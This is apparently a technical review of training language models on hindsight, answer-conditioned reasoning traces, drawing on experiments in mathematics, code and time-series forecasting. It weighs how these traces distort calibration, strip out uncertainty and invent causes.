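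On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, rationalisation raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On two-digit addition, one round of training with it raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%. The gain on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was small (10.1% to 10.7%), perhaps because the hints produced usable rationales for only 0.5% of the training questions.

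Zelikman and colleagues also noted that the method might fail on questions with only two possible answers, because many poor rationales will reach the right answer by chance. They left open how to filter out those rationales. Forecasting questions about whether an event will happen all have only two possible answers.

### The trace as a hidden variable

Probability theory gives a more exact account of what the hint does. Let x be the information available, y the outcome and z the reasoning trace. The training data contain x and y but not z, so statisticians would call z a hidden or latent variable. The probability that the model gives to an outcome is a sum over all the traces it might write:

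p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | z, x)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each trace once the outcome is known, which is called the posterior:

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) p(y | z, x) ÷ p(y | x)

The posterior weights each trace by how likely the model was to write it before the outcome was known, multiplied by the probability the trace gave to that outcome.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with one of two traces. Trace A, which it writes 60% of the time, stresses the reasons to expect the event and ends in a forecast of 70%. Trace B, which it writes the other 40% of the time, ends in a forecast of 30%. Overall, the model gives the event a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

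The posterior probability of trace A is 0.42 ÷ 0.54, or 78%, if the event happens, and 0.18 ÷ 0.46, or 39%, if it does not. A teacher that sampled from the posterior would therefore write trace B for 22% of the events that happened, even though trace B ends in a forecast that they were unlikely. When the teacher wrote trace A, the forecast at the end would still be 70%, not 100%.

If the event really does happen 54% of the time, the share of trace A in the training data is 0.54 × 0.78 + 0.46 × 0.39 = 0.60, exactly where it started. This holds in general:

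Σ p(y | x) p(z | x, y) = p(z | x), summing over the outcomes y

Training on posterior traces therefore leaves a model unchanged if it already predicts outcomes at the right frequencies, and can improve it if it doesn't. For example, if the event actually happens 70% of the time, training raises the share of trace A to 66% and the model's overall probability from 54% to 56%. So hindsight is not harmful in principle, as long as the teacher's traces follow the posterior.

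### Training on this basis: TRICE

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, built a training method called TRICE on this idea. The aim is to raise log p(y | x), the log-probability of the correct answer averaged over all traces. If each trace leads to one definite answer, the direction in which to adjust the model is

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x, y) ∇ log p(z | x)

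The right-hand side is ordinary fine-tuning on traces from the posterior. The difficulty is obtaining such traces, since nobody can list every trace a model might write. TRICE gets them as follows:

1. Store one trace for each question.
2. Have the current model write a new trace without seeing the answer.
3. If the new trace ends in the correct answer, put it in place of the stored one. Otherwise, keep the stored one.
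4. Train on the stored traces that are correct, then return to step 2.

Over many rounds, the stored traces come to resemble samples from the posterior, even though the answer is used only to accept or reject them, except that the starting trace may come from a prompt that contains the answer. Phan and colleagues used such prompts to generate starting traces on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult reasoning tasks. They abandoned this method on GSM8K because training was slower and the results were worse. They suspected that including the answer in the prompt sometimes leads a model to write untrustworthy explanations.

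With Google's PaLM 2-M, TRICE scored 72.8% on BIG-Bench Hard and 74.7% on GSM8K, compared with 62.0% and 53.5% for the group's version of STaR. Training on human-written rationales scored 58.6% on GSM8K. STaR also trained repeatedly on the same few traces and tended to memorise them, so the gaps between TRICE and STaR cannot be attributed to hindsight alone. TRICE's stored trace did not always help. A simpler method, which drew four answer-blind traces per question and trained on the correct ones, scored higher than TRICE on GSM8K (77.9%) but lower on BIG-Bench Hard (64.6%).

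The group also worked out a version for tasks where a trace does not settle the answer. The new trace then replaces the old one with probability

min(1, p(y | new trace, x) ÷ p(y | old trace, x))

Suppose the event in the example happened and trace A is stored. A new trace B replaces it with probability 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 43%, while a new trace A always replaces a stored B. In the long run, trace A is stored 78% of the time, which matches its posterior probability. Phan and colleagues had in mind tasks such as summarising and did not try this rule on forecasts.

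### Why a prompted teacher does something else

Developers who use hindsight rationales usually put the outcome in the teacher's prompt and ask for reasoning that leads to it. This request doesn't make the teacher weigh traces by how plausible they were before the outcome was known. In the gasoline example, the context included reasons to expect both higher prices (the OPEC+ cuts) and lower prices (the end of the summer driving season). Because prices fell, the teacher would probably emphasize the end of the driving season and omit or dismiss the cuts. A posterior sampler would sometimes write a trace in which a rise seemed more likely.

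Even deliberate attempts to train a posterior sampler can go wrong. Phan and colleagues trained a second model, called a guide, to write traces after seeing the correct answer. It learned to copy the ordinary model's reasoning almost to the end and then give the correct answer regardless. In one case, the guide reasoned that a house sale made a loss of $10,000, then gave the answer as 70,000. The guide's token probabilities differed from the ordinary model's by 0.61 nats (the unit of the cross-entropy loss) over the whole of the reasoning and by 42.5 nats over the final answer.

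Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, had more success. Korman gave an "inverse" model the answer in its prompt and trained it to reproduce correct traces from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. With plain fine-tuning, the inverse model tended to ignore the answer, so Korman added a loss term that pushed it to give correct traces a higher probability than incorrect ones. Korman kept a trace for training only if the original model reached the right answer after reading the trace without being shown the answer. On hard problems in Countdown, a game of combining four numbers to reach a target, training on these traces raised the single-attempt success rate from 8% to 19%.

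Answer-conditioned traces can therefore help if a developer takes steps to bring them close to the posterior. But Korman's test would not work unchanged for forecasting, because the traces most likely to pass would be those that made the model certain of the actual outcome.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, warn that students trained on strongly rationalised traces learn a "linear, confident, and non-exploratory" style of reasoning, which fails when the answer is unknown. They also propose a way to measure the answer's influence. At each token of a trace, they compute a model's uncertainty about the next token, first without the answer in its prompt and then with it. They call the average drop in uncertainty "trajectory anchoring". It can be high even if no word of the answer appears in the trace,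 because the answer can influence every token.

The wording of the request matters too. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that most of the damage they measured in mathematics came from telling the model to argue towards the answer, rather than from showing it the answer.

### A confident storyteller

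Now suppose the teacher always writes a confident explanation of the outcome. The event still has a probability of 0.54. If it happens, the teacher explains why it was inevitable and ends with a forecast of 100%. If it doesn't, the teacher explains why it was impossible and ends with a forecast of 0%.

A student that trains on many such cases learns to tell the first story 54% of the time and the second 46% of the time. It has no information about which story is right, so the probability that its story doesn't match the outcome is 0.54 × 0.46 + 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.497. A mismatch gets a Brier score of 1 and a match gets 0, so the student's expected score is also 0.497. The table compares this score with those of other forecasters on the same event.

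| Forecaster | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always states 54% | 0.248 |
| Always states 50% | 0.250 |
| Writes trace A (70%) or trace B (30%) | 0.287 |
| Tells one of two stories, ending in 90% or 10% | 0.407 |
| Tells one of two stories, ending in 100% or 0% | 0.497 |

The storyteller and a student that samples outcomes without reasoning both score twice as badly as the best forecaster. Even a forecaster that always answers 50% does much better than either. Asking the teacher to sound a little less sure helps only partly, as the fourth row shows.

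The average of many forecasts would still be close to 54%, because the student generates the favourable story 54% of the time. Averaging 16 forecasts per question lowers the expected score to 0.264. But this works only if the student has learned to generate each story at the right frequency, which is difficult when most training questions have a single outcome. Someone who reads only one trace would also see no sign of doubt.

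A rationale written after the outcome relies on information that the model trained on it cannot have when forecasting. It also drops uncertainty, describes one course of events where several were possible, and may invent causes. A developer can fix one of these faults and still be left with the others.

### Information the student cannot have

Researchers who train robots and other agents by imitation met this problem before those who train language models, and they call information that only the teacher has "privileged". *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives the example of an agent in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it. The student sees only a few steps ahead, so its best plan is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal is not there. But the teacher never turns back, so the student cannot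 learn this plan by copying. While the goal is out of sight, the student learns to step left or right at random, because the teacher goes each way half the time.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves a general version for language models. In the method studied, the student writes a solution, and the teacher, a copy of the model with a reference solution in its prompt, supplies target probabilities for each token. At best, the student can match the teacher's probabilities averaged over the information hidden from the student. Training cannot close the remaining gap, which equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden information, meaning how much one reveals about the other.

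The same algebra applies to a student that trains on the teacher's finished traces. In the example, the confident storyteller's traces reveal the outcome completely, so the remaining gap is the event's full uncertainty, 0.690 nats. Traces from the posterior reveal only 0.079 nats about the outcome. A teacher that has seen the outcome is therefore much less of a problem if its traces reveal little about it.

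*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same gap and describes how it disrupts training. The gap's effects on the student cancel out when averaged over all the hidden information that might go with a prompt. But a student trains on a few examples at a time, so some of the effect remains. Once the student is close to the average, this remainder mostly pushes it to associate particular prompts with solutions it cannot see. In the paper's experiment, accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then fell, while the student referred to unseen solutions more and more often. One trained model wrote "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation", although its prompt contained no reference solution.

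*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend. The share of traces containing words such as "hint" or "secret" rose during training, whatever kind of hidden information the teacher had. A penalty on these words reduced their use somewhat but did not noticeably change task performance.

A trace dated 31 August that mentions OPEC+'s decision of 5 September obviously uses hindsight, and a developer can catch it by checking dates. It is much harder to catch a trace whose writer used only facts from August but chose them knowing the September prices.

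In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of this kind of training, Robert and Qader (2026) take a useful rule from robotics: privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives. In their example, a driving system that is given the exact layout of a scene can teach a system that has only a camera, because the second system can recover the layout from the image.

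By this rule, forecasting is a harder case than mathematics, because no student can derive the September prices from the August news the way a good enough student can work out that 17 × 24 is 408. In mathematics, the gap between working with and without the solution can shrink as the model gets stronger. Hossain and colleagues cut off failed solutions partway and had the model continue, with and without the reference solution. Seeing the reference solution raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer from 37% to 77% for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 50% to 67% for the larger Qwen3-4B, because the larger model could do more by itself. A stronger forecaster would also close part of the gap, but it could not close the part that comes from chance.

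### Lost uncertainty, single stories and invented causes

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much less doubt a model expresses when it can see the solution. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts, and counted how often it used ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". The model used these words 182.5 times per response when it worked alone and 8.8 times when its prompt included a full solution with all the reasoning. The responses also became shorter, but the rate still fell from about 14 to fewer than 5 per thousand tokens.

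When the prompt included only the short write-up at the end of the solution, the model still used 159.8 of these words. Seeing only an outcome may therefore remove much less doubt than seeing a full argument for it, at least if nobody asks the model to justify the outcome. But any loss of doubt matters more in forecasting, because a forecaster that goes from 54% to 100% has changed its answer, while a student that stops writing "maybe" can still correctly answer 408.

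A trace can include expressions of doubt and still describe only one future. At the end of August, gasoline prices might have drifted down, held steady or jumped on news from OPEC+. A teacher that knows the outcome might write that prices would probably fall, without considering how a change of plan by OPEC+ would affect them. Collecting several traces per example, as Liu and colleagues recommend, helps only if the teacher has not seen the outcome. Traces written at forecast time can reach different forecasts, but a teacher that has seen the outcome and follows its instructions will end every trace with the recorded prices.

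Invented causes are a problem even when every fact in a trace is true and was public at the time. The average price of regular gasoline fell by five cents in the week after Labor Day, and some of that may have been ordinary fluctuation. A teacher that has to explain the fall will still find a cause in the context, such as the end of the driving season. If prices had risen, it could have cited the OPEC+ cuts, which were also in the context.

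Over many examples, the student would see supply cuts cited mainly before rises and the end of summer mainly before falls. It would learn to treat both as having a stronger and more reliable effect than they do. After writing a sentence about supply cuts, it would almost always forecast a rise. Checking the final numbers cannot reveal this problem, because the explanation always agrees with the prices. Zelikman and colleagues found a milder form of it in rationales that ended in correct answers, where the model stated that its answer had the property the question asked for without explaining why.

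## The cost of answer-conditioned traces in mathematics and code

Nobody can write down the one correct line of reasoning for a gasoline forecast, so it is hard to measure how much knowing the outcome distorts a teacher's trace. In mathematics, researchers can test this more cleanly by having one model solve the same problems with and without the answer in its prompt, discarding every trace that ends in a wrong answer, and training a separate student model on each set. All the remaining traces reach the right answer, so a large difference between the students has to come from how the model wrote them.

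### The same problems with and without the answer

Lee and colleagues ran this experiment with Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The answer-blind prompt contained only the problem, and the model had to derive the answer. The answer-conditioned prompt also contained the correct answer, and the model had to write a reasoning trace that arrived at it. The researchers had the model attempt each problem twice with each prompt, and they kept the first correct attempt from each. This left 935 problems with a correct trace of both kinds. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind traces for these problems and another on the answer-conditioned traces.

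The table gives the percentage of problems that each student solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Answer-blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad-level problems) | 71.7 | 44.4 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so training on the answer-blind traces left its score about the same. The model could already solve all 935 training problems and had little to learn from them. The experiment therefore mostly measures damage to an ability the model already had. The damage was larger on harder problems. The two students did equally well on the easiest of the five levels in MATH-500, but were 20 points apart on the two hardest. The AIME test has only 60 problems, but the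 gap was at least 26 points in each of the three runs.

### Trace length and early answers

The answer-conditioned traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so the student trained on them might have scored lower because it learned to think too little. To check this, the group cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its counterpart, keeping the correct answer, and trained another student on the shortened traces. This student scored 95.0% on MATH-500, which rules out length as the main cause.

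At test time, the answer-conditioned student wrote longer traces than the answer-blind one. It gave no usable answer within the 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. It was also 9.5 points less accurate on the problems that both students answered.

The two sets of traces differ most visibly in where the answer first appears. It came within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the answer-conditioned traces and 26.6% of the answer-blind ones, where the model probably found some easy answers quickly. The student trained on answer-conditioned traces also tended to state its answer early, even though its prompt contained no answer. On MATH-500, its final answer appeared in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student. When the answer-conditioned student's final answer was wrong, the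 rate was 74.2%. It had apparently learned to name an answer before working it out and then stick with it.

Lee and colleagues split the answer-conditioned traces into two groups to test whether these early statements lowered scores. In one training run, a student trained on the 438 traces with an early answer scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and a student trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. The two groups cover different problems, so the researchers also trained students on the answer-blind traces for the same problems. Those students scored 94.0% and 94.8%, which means the choice of problems explains almost none of the gap.

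They then deleted the line where the answer first appeared in each of the 438 early-answer traces. That line was typically about 1.4% of the text. The student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points (83%) that had separated this group from its answer-blind counterpart.

Most of the harm here came from one easily found line, although Peng and colleagues had warned that a known answer can influence every token of a trace. The remaining 5.2 points may reflect subtler effects of that kind, or later lines that repeat the answer.

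### Seeing the answer and arguing towards it

The answer-conditioned prompt contained both the answer and an instruction to reach it. To separate their effects, the group kept the answer and changed only the instruction.

| Instruction to the model writing the traces | Student's score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Answer visible, argue towards it | 78.9 |
| Answer visible, derive from scratch and state it only at the end | 90.7 |
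| Answer visible, neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7 |
| Answer visible, neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3 |
| Answer not visible | 95.1 |

With a neutral instruction, including the answer in the prompt lowered scores by only about one point. The true drop may be nearer two, because the group trained the two neutral students with a memory-saving variant of its procedure, and an answer-blind student trained that way scored 96.2% in its single run. Either way, most of the total drop came from the instruction to argue towards the answer.

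Developers often request answer-conditioned traces only for problems a model has failed to solve unaided, as in STaR. Lee and colleagues imitated this by adding such traces for the problems Qwen3-8B had failed. The added traces made up 45.8% of the combined training set and lowered the student's score from 95.2% to 91.2%, even though they covered problems that the answer-blind set lacked.

### Other models, code and multiple-choice tests

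The group repeated the main experiment with seven more models, training each on its own traces. The table's last column shows how much more often a model stated the answer in the first fifth of a trace when it was given the answer. The other columns give MATH-500 scores.

| Model | Before training | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Rise in early answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 26.2 |
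| Qwen3-4B | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 26.6 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 20.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | −0.2 |

The answer-blind student always scored higher, by 1.2 to 29.8 points. Its lead was larger for models that more often stated a visible answer early, with a correlation of 0.96. Because that tendency shows up in the traces, the group could predict the loss before training. For Llama-Nemotron-8B it predicted a loss of 17.4 points and then measured 17.6. Eight models are a small sample, though, and six of the rows come from a single training run. The group also excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students collapsed to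 below 5%.

In these tests each model was both teacher and student, whereas a forecasting developer will usually use a larger teacher. The harm can also occur when the teacher and student are different models. When Qwen3-8B learned from answer-conditioned traces written by Llama-Nemotron-8B or GLM-Z1-9B, its score fell by 14.8 and 10.2 points respectively. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost an average of 6.9 points when trained on Qwen3-8B's answer-conditioned traces, but the three runs ranged from a loss of 16.8 points to a gain of 0.2.

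For code, the "answer" was a reference program. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to short programming problems with and without seeing it, and the group kept the 379 problems where both solutions passed all the tests. The answer-blind student then solved 68.3% of the problems in MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, and the answer-conditioned student solved 58.8%. The gap on a second test, HumanEval+, was about the same size but statistically weaker. The traces showed a similar pattern to those in mathematics. Of the answer-conditioned traces, 13.0% copied a fragment of the reference program word for word in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 1.3% of the answer-blind ones.

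The answer-conditioned mathematics student did about as well as the answer-blind one on multiple-choice tests. The answer-blind student scored 54.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 37.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The answer-conditioned student scored 54.0% and 40.2%. Lee and colleagues suggest that picking an option needs little derivation. That explanation fits MMLU better than GPQA-Diamond, where many questions take several steps to solve. Both students trained only on mathematics, so we can't infer from these scores how a student trained on answer-conditioned traces for multiple-choice questions would perform.

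### The loss of expressed uncertainty

A student can pick up certainty from a teacher with hidden information, as well as the habit of naming the answer early. The 7-billion-parameter model that Kim and colleagues tested almost stopped expressing doubt when its prompt included a full solution. Its greater certainty was justified, because it solved 98% of the problems with the solution and 30% without it. Its average uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, also fell by 43%, so the change was not limited to its wording.

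To see what a student would learn from such responses, the group fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses of each kind. The table shows the model's scores on four mathematics tests.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| 800 unguided responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| 800 solution-guided responses | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

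The prompt here supplied a correct solution and told the model to solve the original problem correctly, without asking it to justify anything. Lee and colleagues found that showing a model the answer did almost no harm when the request was neutral, but their model was given only the final answer. A model given a full solution can condense the argument in it, and a student trained on the condensed version is never shown how to find that argument.

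The guided responses were also much shorter, at about 2,000 tokens compared with 12,000. The length control by Lee and colleagues doesn't settle whether this mattered, because it shortened traces by far less. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from missing expressions of doubt and how much from missing intermediate steps.

A companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), removed expressions of doubt without revealing any answers. It told models to proceed "without expressing uncertainty or doubt" and fine-tuned each one on 800 of its own correct traces. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, a loss of six problems, and a 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, a loss of eleven. Training on traces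 without doubt can evidently remove much of a model's ability even when no hidden information is involved.

The same paper suggests why doubt is useful. An error in a proof often produces no visible contradiction, so the model keeps building on it unless something makes it check. The researchers cut off failed attempts partway and inserted a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?", with no hint about where the error was. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer. Restarting without the remark also rescued some attempts, but almost none that had got 90% of the way through. Across four reasoning models, only about a quarter of the doubts that arose without a visible error concerned reasoning that had gone wrong. Checking is still worthwhile, because an unnecessary check adds only a few tokens and a missed error makes the answer wrong.

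Kim and colleagues tested the same idea during reinforcement learning. They used GRPO, a method in which a model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. When they also penalised ten words that express uncertainty, the model's responses became shorter and its scores fell.

### Why the same method helped in chemistry

Some student models do better when they express less doubt. SDPO, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, had beaten GRPO on chemistry questions while making responses shorter and more confident. But when Kim and colleagues used SDPO in mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

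They attribute the difference to how varied the questions were. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six main types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions came from the same set. A student trained on hundreds of examples of a routine can safely apply it without hesitating. The mathematics set had 14,000 different problems, and the tests used new ones, so the student regularly had to work out how to solve unfamiliar problems.

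The group checked this by varying the number of mathematics problems used for training from 1 to 512. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it scored lower than GRPO even on the training problems. On unfamiliar tests, scores fell the most for the students trained on the fewest problems. The chemistry test contained no new types of question, so it could not have revealed such a loss.

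In one example, an AIME problem asks how many ways a grid of two rows and three columns can be filled with digits so that, reading rows and columns as numbers, the two rows add up to 999 and the three columns add up to 99. The self-distilled model worked out that the digits in each column must sum to 9 and that the top row must sum to 8. It then counted ten choices for each column and answered 1,000, without applying the condition on the top row. It checked the example given in the problem, but that example satisfied both conditions, so the check did not expose the error. The GRPO-trained model repeatedly checked whether it had missed a constraint and found the right answer, 45.

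Later experiments make it less clear that the hidden information itself is to blame. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) varied what the self-distillation teacher could see and averaged the results over five models. The figures are point changes in accuracy on mathematics tests for students trained on responses of up to 256 or 1,024 tokens.

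| Extra information in the teacher's prompt | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

When responses were long, giving the teacher a solution to a different problem did about as much harm as giving it the right solution. Li and colleagues also gave some teachers wrong final answers, and their students did about as well as those whose teachers had the right ones. Both groups of students improved on the untrained model with Qwen3-1.7B and did worse than it with OLMo-3-7B-Think. If knowing the correct answer caused the harm, wrong answers should have changed the result. Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher's targets depend on its whole prompt and on whether it reasons in the same mode as the student. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026)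 similarly found that teachers that saw only the problem often did at least as well as teachers that saw the solution.

These results weaken the case from self-distillation more than the case from Lee and colleagues' experiment. A self-distillation teacher only scores text that the student has written, and when Li and colleagues gave a teacher the final answer, its top choice for the next token matched the student's 98% of the time. The model in Lee and colleagues' experiment wrote its traces itself, under instructions to reach the answer.

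The poor result for final answers alone still matters for forecasting, because a recorded gasoline price is a final answer with no reasoning attached. Robert and Qader hold that extra information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, but they note that a worked solution at least supplies the reasoning that leads to the answer. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, argue that the danger is greatest when the teacher sees only a short answer, because it then has to make up a derivation.

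### What carries over to forecasting

The loss of doubt in the traces matters more when the answer is itself a probability. The model that solved 30% of problems alone and 98% with the solution would be well calibrated at 98% confidence when it has the solution. A student model that copied this confidence but solved only 30% of problems without the solution would have an expected Brier score of 0.67, compared with 0.21 if its stated confidence were 30%.

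Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, measured stated confidence after self-distillation from a teacher that had an expert demonstration in its prompt. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from 89.7% to 97.2%. Accuracy rose further, from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap between the two narrowed, although the paper describes the result as worsening overconfidence. The tool-use results are more worrying because confidence reached 99.6% with an accuracy of 67.6%, and the chance that a correct response received higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. A forecaster like this would give nearly every event the same probability, which would make its forecasts almost useless.

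The experiments by Lee and colleagues also show that a trace can pass every check on its final answer and still be bad training material. This should hold for forecasting too, where a teacher given the outcome can pass such a check every time. The finding about instructions should also apply to forecasting, since most developers who use hindsight rationales instruct the teacher to explain the outcome.

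The harm from merely seeing the answer is less likely to be mild in forecasting. A model that knows the answer to a multiplication can still work it out properly, but no teacher can derive September's gasoline prices from August's news. A teacher told to derive the price first and reveal it at the end would have to either arrive at a different number or favor the facts that point to the right one. Deleting the sentence that states the price would not help much, because the price would still have influenced which facts were chosen.

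The size of the losses is weak evidence about forecasting, because Qwen3-8B began near the top of the scale and had little room to improve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B began at 79.6%, and answer-conditioned traces raised its score to 82.4%, although answer-blind traces raised it to 89.7%. The PostTime comparison looks more like the DeepSeek result, since hindsight rationales improved the student, but not enough to beat the base forecast.

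The chemistry result offers forecasters little hope, even though a model that repeatedly forecasts the same 88 series also faces few types of question. A familiar type of chemistry question can be answered with a known method, but no such method exists for a price series, however familiar. The companion paper by Kim and colleagues points out that a model needs to express less uncertainty when outside observations can expose its mistakes. A base forecast can expose some mistakes by showing that a number is implausible, but it could not have shown on 31 August that OPEC+ would change its plans five days later.

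## Forecasting systems trained on hindsight rationales

In the PostTime comparison, the student trained on hindsight rationales did slightly worse than its base forecast, but good results have been reported for several other forecasting systems trained on such rationales. Most of these systems also learn from outcomes in another way, through reinforcement learning or a separate numerical model, so it is hard to tell how much the rationales contribute.

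### Time-R1

Liu and colleagues cite Time-R1 as an example of the practice they wanted to change. To build it, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model receives past values and a description of the dataset, with no news and no base forecast, and in most tests it has to write the next 96 values. The group prepared the training traces as follows:

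1. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, forecast each training example from its history.
2. The group kept the forecast with the lowest squared error, along with its reasoning.
3. They gave this reasoning back to DeepSeek-R1 together with the true future values, and asked it to revise the reasoning so that it led to those values.

Each training response ended in the true values, so the student learned from hindsight rationales and was also fitted directly to the outcomes. It made one pass through 3,000 examples. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the student wrote its own forecasts and was rewarded for their accuracy and format.

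The table shows mean squared error on three datasets. ETTh1 and ETTm2 contain readings from electricity transformers, and Wind contains wind measurements. TimeMixer is a numerical model that developers normally train separately for each dataset.

| Forecaster | ETTh1 | ETTm2 | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight fine-tuning only | 13.22 | 12.59 | 3,424 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 6.36 | 6.37 | 1,633 |
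| Both (Time-R1) | 5.88 | 5.67 | 1,354 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without training | 6.71 | 7.01 | 4,047 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 9.99 | 9.49 | 1,712 |
| TimeMixer | 6.01 | 5.71 | 1,381 |

With hindsight fine-tuning alone, the student's error on ETTh1 was about a third higher than that of TimesFM-2.5. It was also nearly twice that of the student's teacher, DeepSeek-R1, when the teacher forecast without seeing the answers. Zhou and colleagues examined an example of the student's reasoning and found that it superficially imitated the patterns in the traces and that its logic was flawed.

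The same fine-tuning was useful, however, as a warm-up for reinforcement learning. It lowered the final error by 8% on ETTh1, 11% on ETTm2 and 17% on Wind, compared with reinforcement learning alone. This moved the system from slightly behind TimeMixer to slightly ahead of it on all three datasets. The group says the warm-up teaches the output format and makes later training more stable. Reinforcement learning then scores the model on its own forecasts, which can correct faults learned in the first stage.

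At least one of the fine-tuning-only figures for ETTm2 must be wrong. The group reports a mean absolute error of 3.7759 and a mean squared error of 12.5940, but mean squared error cannot be smaller than the square of mean absolute error, which here is 14.26. The two figures are exactly 2 and 4 higher, respectively, than those for a model trained without one of the reward terms, which suggests a copying mistake. The ETTh1 figures do not contradict each other, but an independent replication would be valuable.

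Time-R1 also lacks a control trained on forecast-time reasoning. The group already had the original reasoning DeepSeek-R1 wrote before it was given the future values, and could have fine-tuned a second student on it. Without that student, we can't tell whether the first stage did poorly because of the revised reasoning, the recorded values at the end or too little training. The original reasoning might also have been a better warm-up.

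### Whether the forecast depends on the trace

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether Time-R1 uses its written reasoning. In one test, they changed the reward so that the model gave its forecast directly. In two others, they kept the trained model but replaced its trace at test time, first with a trace from another example and then with an edited version that reversed the main conclusions, such as changing a rising trend to a falling one. The table shows how much each change raised mean squared error.

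| Change | ETTh1 | ETTm2 | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| Trace from another example | 10.9% | 11.5% | 17.5% |
| Conclusions reversed | 14.1% | 15.1% | 22.3% |

Time-R1's forecasts depend on the text of its reasoning trace, since a misleading trace did more harm than having no trace. But a version that wrote no trace was only 3% to 7% worse, so most of the model's accuracy does not require one. The tests used the model after reinforcement learning, so they do not show whether the hindsight rationales taught it anything useful about forecasting.

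### TFRBench and its reference explanations

*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) used hindsight in a more limited way, to produce reference explanations for grading the reasoning of forecasting systems. Its procedure searches the web for events in both the history and the forecast window, so the model that writes the reasoning may know about an earnings report released during that window, but it does not see the future values.

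Without access to the future values, the model writes several candidate traces and a separate forecasting step turns each one into numbers. The procedure then uses the future values to help choose the best trace. If that trace's forecast fails to beat a seasonal naive forecast, a checking step examines the error and gives the model feedback on which assumptions to change. This can happen for up to three rounds, and the feedback can reveal a good deal about the outcome.

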